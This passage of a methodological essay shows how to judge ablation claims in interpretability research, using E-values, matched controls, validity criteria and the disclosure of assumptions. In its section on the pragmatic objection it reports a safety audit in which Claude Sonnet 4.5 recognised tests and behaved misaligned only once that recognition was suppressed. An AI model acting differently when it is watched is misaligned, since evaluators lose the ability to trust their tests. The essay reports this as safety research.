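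*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that there are many ways to define the relative importance of measured and hidden variables, and each leads to a different robustness check. A common method is to leave out one measured covariate at a time and record the largest change in the estimate. In the regression on heads, leaving out norm would raise the estimate from 0.30 to about 0.40 nats, a change of 0.10. If leaving out any other covariate changed the estimate by no more than this, hidden confounding would have to be about three times as strong as measured confounding to reduce the estimate to zero.

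McClean and colleagues point out that researchers who follow this practice rarely justify their choice of comparison and ignore the uncertainty in the measured change. If the 0.10 could plausibly be anything from 0.02 to 0.18, the multiple could be anything from 15 to 1.7. Their method includes this uncertainty in the confidence interval, which can make the interval wider or narrower. They also note that leaving out one variable at a time can mislead when several are similar. If a study records both a head's layer and the number of layers after it, dropping only one changes nothing because the other carries the same information, so the researcher should drop both together.

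Critics also object that a study may have several hidden confounders, while the E-value seems to describe only one. VanderWeele and Ding reply that their two ratios can describe any number of confounders jointly. For regressions, Cinelli and colleagues show that a single confounder with a given explanatory power produces at least as much bias as several with the same combined power. Both replies are mathematically sound, but a reader who considers candidate confounders one at a time can still underestimate their combined bias.

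Suppose every labelled head has five hidden properties, each of which occurs independently in half of the other heads. Each property doubles the risk of harm, and the effects multiply. One property alone inflates the risk ratio by a factor of 4/3, which is far too little to explain a ratio of 4, but all five together inflate it by a factor of (4/3)⁵ = 4.2, which is enough. Each property is far weaker than the E-value of 7.46, so a researcher who dismissed them one at a time as too weak would wrongly conclude that hidden confounding could not explain the result.

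## Judging and reporting an ablation claim

A reader can judge an ablation study in five steps: identify the exact claim; list the rival explanations for it; mark each as controlled, measured but uncontrolled, or unmeasured; work out how strong the uncontrolled ones would have to be to overturn the claim; and choose wording that the evidence supports. The claim comes first because a rival explanation for one claim can be irrelevant to another. Huang's study is a good test case because its published numbers support one claim about the five selected heads but not another.

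### Identifying the claim

"Zeroing these heads makes the right word less likely", "these heads matter more than others" and "these heads copy words" could all describe the same ablation. They need different calculations because different things could make them wrong:

| Claim | What could make it wrong | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing these components changes behaviour on prompts like these | Faulty code, or chance in the choice of prompts | The effect on held-out prompts, with its interval |
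| These components have larger effects than similar ones | The same, or controls that are not similar | The held-out difference from matched controls |
| Components with this label have larger effects because of the labelled function | Other properties that tend to accompany the label | An E-value, a robustness value or Rosenbaum's Γ, with a benchmark |
| This component performs a named function | Collateral effects of the ablation | The further bias that would cancel what remains after control tasks |

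The claim should also specify the model, the replacement value, the prompts and the outcome measure. These details make it narrower but easier to defend. For example, if the damage occurred because zeros are unnatural values for these heads, "these heads copy words" could be wrong, but "zeroing these heads makes the right word less likely" would still be true.

If a paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than its results section, the reader should judge the claim in the abstract, since more people will read it. Small words can change a claim's strength. For example, Joshi and colleagues point out that "the circuit" is a stronger claim than "a circuit".

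### Marking the rival explanations

The list can start from the eight candidates in the earlier table of unmeasured confounders. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V4 — Alternative Exclusion* gives a shorter list for claims about circuits. The component may be a general-purpose hub, or it may correlate with the behaviour without causing it. The finding may reflect the network's architecture instead of what the network learned, or it may reflect the particular prompts. The researcher has to cite evidence against each alternative or state that it remains unresolved.

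For the claim that Huang's five heads copy words, the marks would be:

| Rival explanation | Mark | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|---|
| The code ablated a mixture of heads | Controlled | Tests of the code before each experiment |
| The heads came top by chance | Controlled | Effects on held-out sequences |
| Any heads in these layers do this much damage | Controlled | 1,000 layer-matched sets |
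| The heads also serve other tasks | Measured but uncontrolled | A loss of 0.273 nats on addition |
| Heads with large outputs do more damage | Unmeasured | None |
| Zeros disturb later layers | Unmeasured | Zero ablation only |
| Later components hide part of the loss | Unmeasured | None |
| The heads supply information that other heads use to copy | Unmeasured | None |
| The result holds only for the four-word template | Unmeasured | One template |

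The loss on addition counts as uncontrolled because general damage need not be equally large on both tasks.

A comparison with one random set of heads would not control for any of these. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) notes that researchers can remove most heads without measurable loss. A single unmatched random baseline is therefore uninformative, because almost any head with an effect would beat it.

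A claim that a component is unimportant also needs evidence that the method can detect importance. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* describes a study by Kendiukhov of a genomics model. Removing the heads ranked highest for gene regulation did no damage at any dose, while removing twenty random heads did. Kendiukhov checked that the interventions worked as intended before interpreting this result, but had no positive control to show that the method could recover a known causal structure.

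### Do the five heads have larger effects than their neighbours?

Zeroing the selected heads raised the loss by 0.361 nats more than zeroing layer-matched heads (0.412 against 0.051). Calculating an E-value or a robustness value for this gap would be a mistake. Those formulas assess whether a hidden property could cause both the label and the effect, but Huang labelled these heads because of their effects, so the label has no influence on the effect that a confounder could imitate.

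The formulas would still give a high robustness value for a label that contains no information except that a head's effect was large. Suppose the effects of 144 heads follow a normal distribution, stay the same from one set of prompts to the next, and are unrelated to any shared function. If a researcher labels the five heads with the largest effects, their effects will exceed the others by about 2.3 standard deviations on average, and a regression of effect on label will give a t-value of about 5.5. The robustness value is then about 0.37, higher than the 0.286 in the earlier example of heads labelled by their attention pattern.

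The main risk to this claim is that the heads ranked highest by chance, which held-out replication addresses directly. The lower end of the interval for the selected heads, 0.353 nats, is more than three times the 95th percentile of the layer-matched sets, 0.098 nats. In the larger rerun, ablating the selected heads also had a greater effect than ablating either kind of control set. The claim is therefore well supported for zero ablation on this template in GPT-2 small.

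Ablating these heads may do more damage because their outputs are large, but that would explain the claim that it does more damage rather than refute it. Output size is a rival explanation only if someone claims that the damage is greater because the heads copy.

### Do the five heads copy words?

The functional claim has much less room for error. The 0.412 nats lost on copying exceed the 0.273 nats lost on addition by only 0.139, so a further bias of that size would explain the difference.

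The random sets of heads give some idea of whether a bias of that size is plausible. Nobody chose them for copying, so they show how much the effects on the two tasks can differ for other reasons. About 8% of the random sets had a difference of at least 0.139 nats. In the rerun, the selected heads' difference was 0.056 nats, and about 27% of the random sets matched or exceeded it.

This benchmark could overstate the plausible bias, because some random sets will include heads that really do copy. It could also understate the bias for the selected heads. The random sets did much less damage than the selected heads, only 0.029 nats on average, and heads that disrupt the network more will probably disrupt two tasks by more unequal amounts. Either way, a requirement of 0.139 nats is modest, and 0.056 is very small.

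The numbers do not rule out that some of the five heads copy. If general disruption is smaller on copying than on addition, or if later components offset part of the loss, copying could account for more than 0.139 nats. The functional claim about the set of five is unsupported. The claim that the three heads in the first layer are induction heads is false, for the architectural reason given earlier.

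A fixed cut-off would not settle the question. Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity* proposes a specificity ratio, which divides the proportion of performance lost on the target task by the proportion lost on another task. It calls a ratio of 1.0 to 1.5 weak, 1.5 to 3.0 moderate and anything higher strong. Huang's averages can earn all three grades:

| Measure of loss | Copying | Addition | Ratio | Grade |
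|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the right answer's probability | 34% | 24% | 1.4 | Weak |
| Nats | 0.412 | 0.273 | 1.51 | Moderate |
| Nats, as a share of the normal log-probability | 50% | 4% | 13.5 | Strong |

The last row applies the formula literally to log-probabilities. The heads look specific in that row mainly because the model was so bad at addition before the ablation that its log-probability was already far from zero. A study that reports only a ratio or a grade could therefore mislead readers even if it contains no errors.

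Mechanistic Validity also recommends a control task related to the target. For the task of working out which of two people receives something, it lists subject-verb agreement as an informative control and modular arithmetic as a trivial one. By that reasoning, addition is a lenient control for copying, since ablating copying heads should hardly affect it. The large loss on addition is therefore stronger evidence against the functional claim than the same loss on a closely related task would be.

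### Choosing the wording

The wording should become stronger only when the evidence does:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The effect exceeds matched controls on held-out prompts, with one replacement value | "Zeroing these heads lowers performance on these prompts more than zeroing others in the same layers" |
| The same holds with several replacement values | "Removing the information these heads carry about each prompt lowers performance on these prompts" |
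| The effect also exceeds that on related tasks, by more than the plausible bias | "These heads contribute specifically to copying" |
| Disrupting only the copying pattern also has most of the effect | "These heads contribute by copying" |
| Plausible bias could cancel the remaining effect | "The result is consistent with copying, but general disruption could explain it" |

Huang's results for GPT-2 small support the first row. They also fit the last row, although even "consistent with copying" is too strong a claim for the first-layer heads.

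Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* treats such limited wording as normal, since most findings about circuits have passed only some of the relevant tests. For a component that the model needs but that nobody has shown to be sufficient, Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity* suggests the phrase "causally implicated, not localized". This phrase describes the five heads reasonably well, as long as readers understand that it applies only to the tested prompts.

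### What published standards require

Mechanistic Validity is the most detailed standard for claims that a component implements a particular computation. Its *Criteria* lists 27 conditions under five kinds of validity. The closest to this report's subject is *Criterion I5 — Confound Control*, which a study passes if collateral disruption to other components does not explain the effect. The researcher has to compare ablating the component with ablating the full circuit, and compare mean, zero and resample ablation. A study with only one ablation method, such as Huang's, would get a partial pass.

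The formal version of the criterion requires consistent results from at least two ablation methods. It also gives remedies for three collateral effects: resample ablation for unnatural activations, ablating components separately and together for backup components, and repeating the ablation with frozen normalisation for changes in normalisation.

These are all known rival explanations. The criterion sets no threshold for unmeasured confounding, and neither do the other 26. The framework's numerical limits apply to effects that the researcher has measured. For example, ablating a circuit has to remove more than 10% of performance, while ablating a random set of equal size has to remove less than 5%. The "sensitivity" criterion concerns how reliably a method detects real circuits. The criterion on alternative exclusion comes closest to addressing unmeasured confounding, because it requires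 researchers to list unresolved rivals, but they don't have to work out how strong those rivals would need to be to explain the effect.

Agreement between ablation methods is also weaker evidence than the criterion implies. Suppose removing a head raises the model's loss by 0.40 nats, 0.10 from disabling copying and 0.30 from disabling another function. Zero, mean and resample ablation could all give about 0.40 nats, because they all remove both functions. The head would pass the formal version of the criterion even though three quarters of its effect has nothing to do with copying. The framework relies on its separate specificity criterion to detect this, so neither criterion is much use alone.

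Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* marks both specificity and confound control as "not tested" for a famous result, the 26-head circuit that GPT-2 small uses to work out which person receives something. The original study used only mean ablation. The overall verdict is "causally suggestive", the second of five tiers, because Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* limits the tier according to the weakest kind of evidence. This rule is sensible for functional claims, since a precise estimate of an effect can't make up for a missing test of what caused it.

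### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a reporting rule rather than a list of tests. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the data to support a causal conclusion. In Huang's comparison of tasks, one such assumption is that general disruption lowers performance on copying as much as on addition.

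Under their proposal, a paper would state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. It would list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing each one. For every core assumption, the researchers would provide a direct test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of the finding that would count against it. They would also explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail. Because sensitivity analysis is one of three options, a paper could follow the rule without calculating a threshold.

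Lin and Liu support the proposal with an audit of ten interpretability papers. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. None included a test that Lin and Liu thought could falsify the causal claim, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Eight at least partly treated a validation metric, such as the size of an ablation effect, as enough to establish the causal claim.

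Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately instead of sampling at random, and one person coded them all, so the counts don't show how common these omissions are. They then had two people code 30 papers, and again found that none of them had a dedicated section. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't show a section in the main text, so the second result adds almost nothing to the first.

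The coders also disagreed about more subtle judgements. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% of papers, and the agreement corrected for chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a metric for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They acknowledge these limits and argue that the proposal depends on the logic of causal claims, not on the audit. That seems right, because a claim about copying needs an assumption about general disruption regardless of how many other papers omit theirs.

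Such a rule could produce sections that researchers copy from one paper to the next. Lin and Liu raise this objection themselves and suggest that reviewers distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory lists. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They write that the field has no widely enforced standards for auditing experiments, and propose a public platform where researchers would keep adding replications, criticisms and negative results to published studies.

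Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder to comply in name only. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, intervene with proper controls, and then check that the claim holds on new kinds of data. Bugaud applied this to a proposed mechanism in small recurrent networks, and 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed the thresholds set in advance. A researcher could do the same for hidden bias by writing down its largest plausible value before measuring the effect. This would make it harder to dismiss a bias of 0.139 nats as implausibly large after finding that it would overturn the result.

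### The pragmatic objection

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this much attention to causes. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argue that researchers should judge progress by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen because success would be evidence of progress towards a real goal.

Their main example is a safety audit at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising that they were tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without fully understanding how the model recognises a test.

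The DeepMind team also cite their own work on sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 on these and judged their progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but now think this taught them little. They learned more from a proxy task, which tested their prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction mostly turned out to be false.

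Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite the same failure of autoencoder classifiers on unfamiliar data, and edited models that return to their old answers when someone paraphrases the question. They accept that knowing a method works may be enough for exploration, but argue that in safety-critical uses people also need to know when it will stop working.

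The two sides are closer than they seem, because the proxy task exposed the weakness of the autoencoder classifiers by testing them on unfamiliar data, which is the kind of evidence Joshi and colleagues want. In an ablation study, whether hidden bias matters depends on how the result will be used. A researcher who wants to suppress a behaviour on a known kind of prompt can measure whether ablating a head does so without knowing the head's function. Hidden bias in the claim about that function becomes a problem when someone uses the claim to predict what the head will do elsewhere.

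Even the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on a causal assumption. The 8% is a better estimate of the model's true rate of misaligned behaviour only if subtracting the direction revealed that behaviour rather than caused it. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same length is one way to test this. The pragmatic view reduces the number of claims that need checking, but a useful result can still depend on one.

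### Two model paragraphs

Huang's published numbers are enough to write a reporting paragraph for each check. The first covers the confounders that the study controlled:

> Zeroing five heads of GPT-2 small lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474) on 100 copying sequences not used to select the heads. Zeroing five other heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.051 nats on average across 1,000 such sets (middle 90% 0.001 to 0.098), and no set lowered it as much as the selected heads did. Tests confirmed that the code zeroed only the intended head. The comparison controls for layer but not for the size of the heads' outputs. All results come from zero ablation and one four-word template. They support the claim that zeroing these heads harms copying on this template more than zeroing other heads in the same layers.

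The second covers hidden bias in the functional claim. A study that labelled its heads without looking at their effects would instead report an E-value or robustness value for both the estimate and its confidence limit, alongside the strength of a measured confounder.

If these heads copy words, lost copying must account for part of the 0.412-nat increase in loss. Zeroing the same heads also raised the loss by 0.273 nats on addition problems, which have no repeated words to copy. If general disruption is equally large on both tasks, 0.139 nats remain, and a further bias of that size would account for them. About 8% of random sets of five heads showed a difference between tasks at least this large. In a rerun with 500 sequences, the difference fell to 0.056 nats, which about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded. The study did not measure compensation by later components or the effects of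 other replacement values. A bias large enough to explain the remaining effect is therefore plausible, and the results do not support the claim that these heads copy words.
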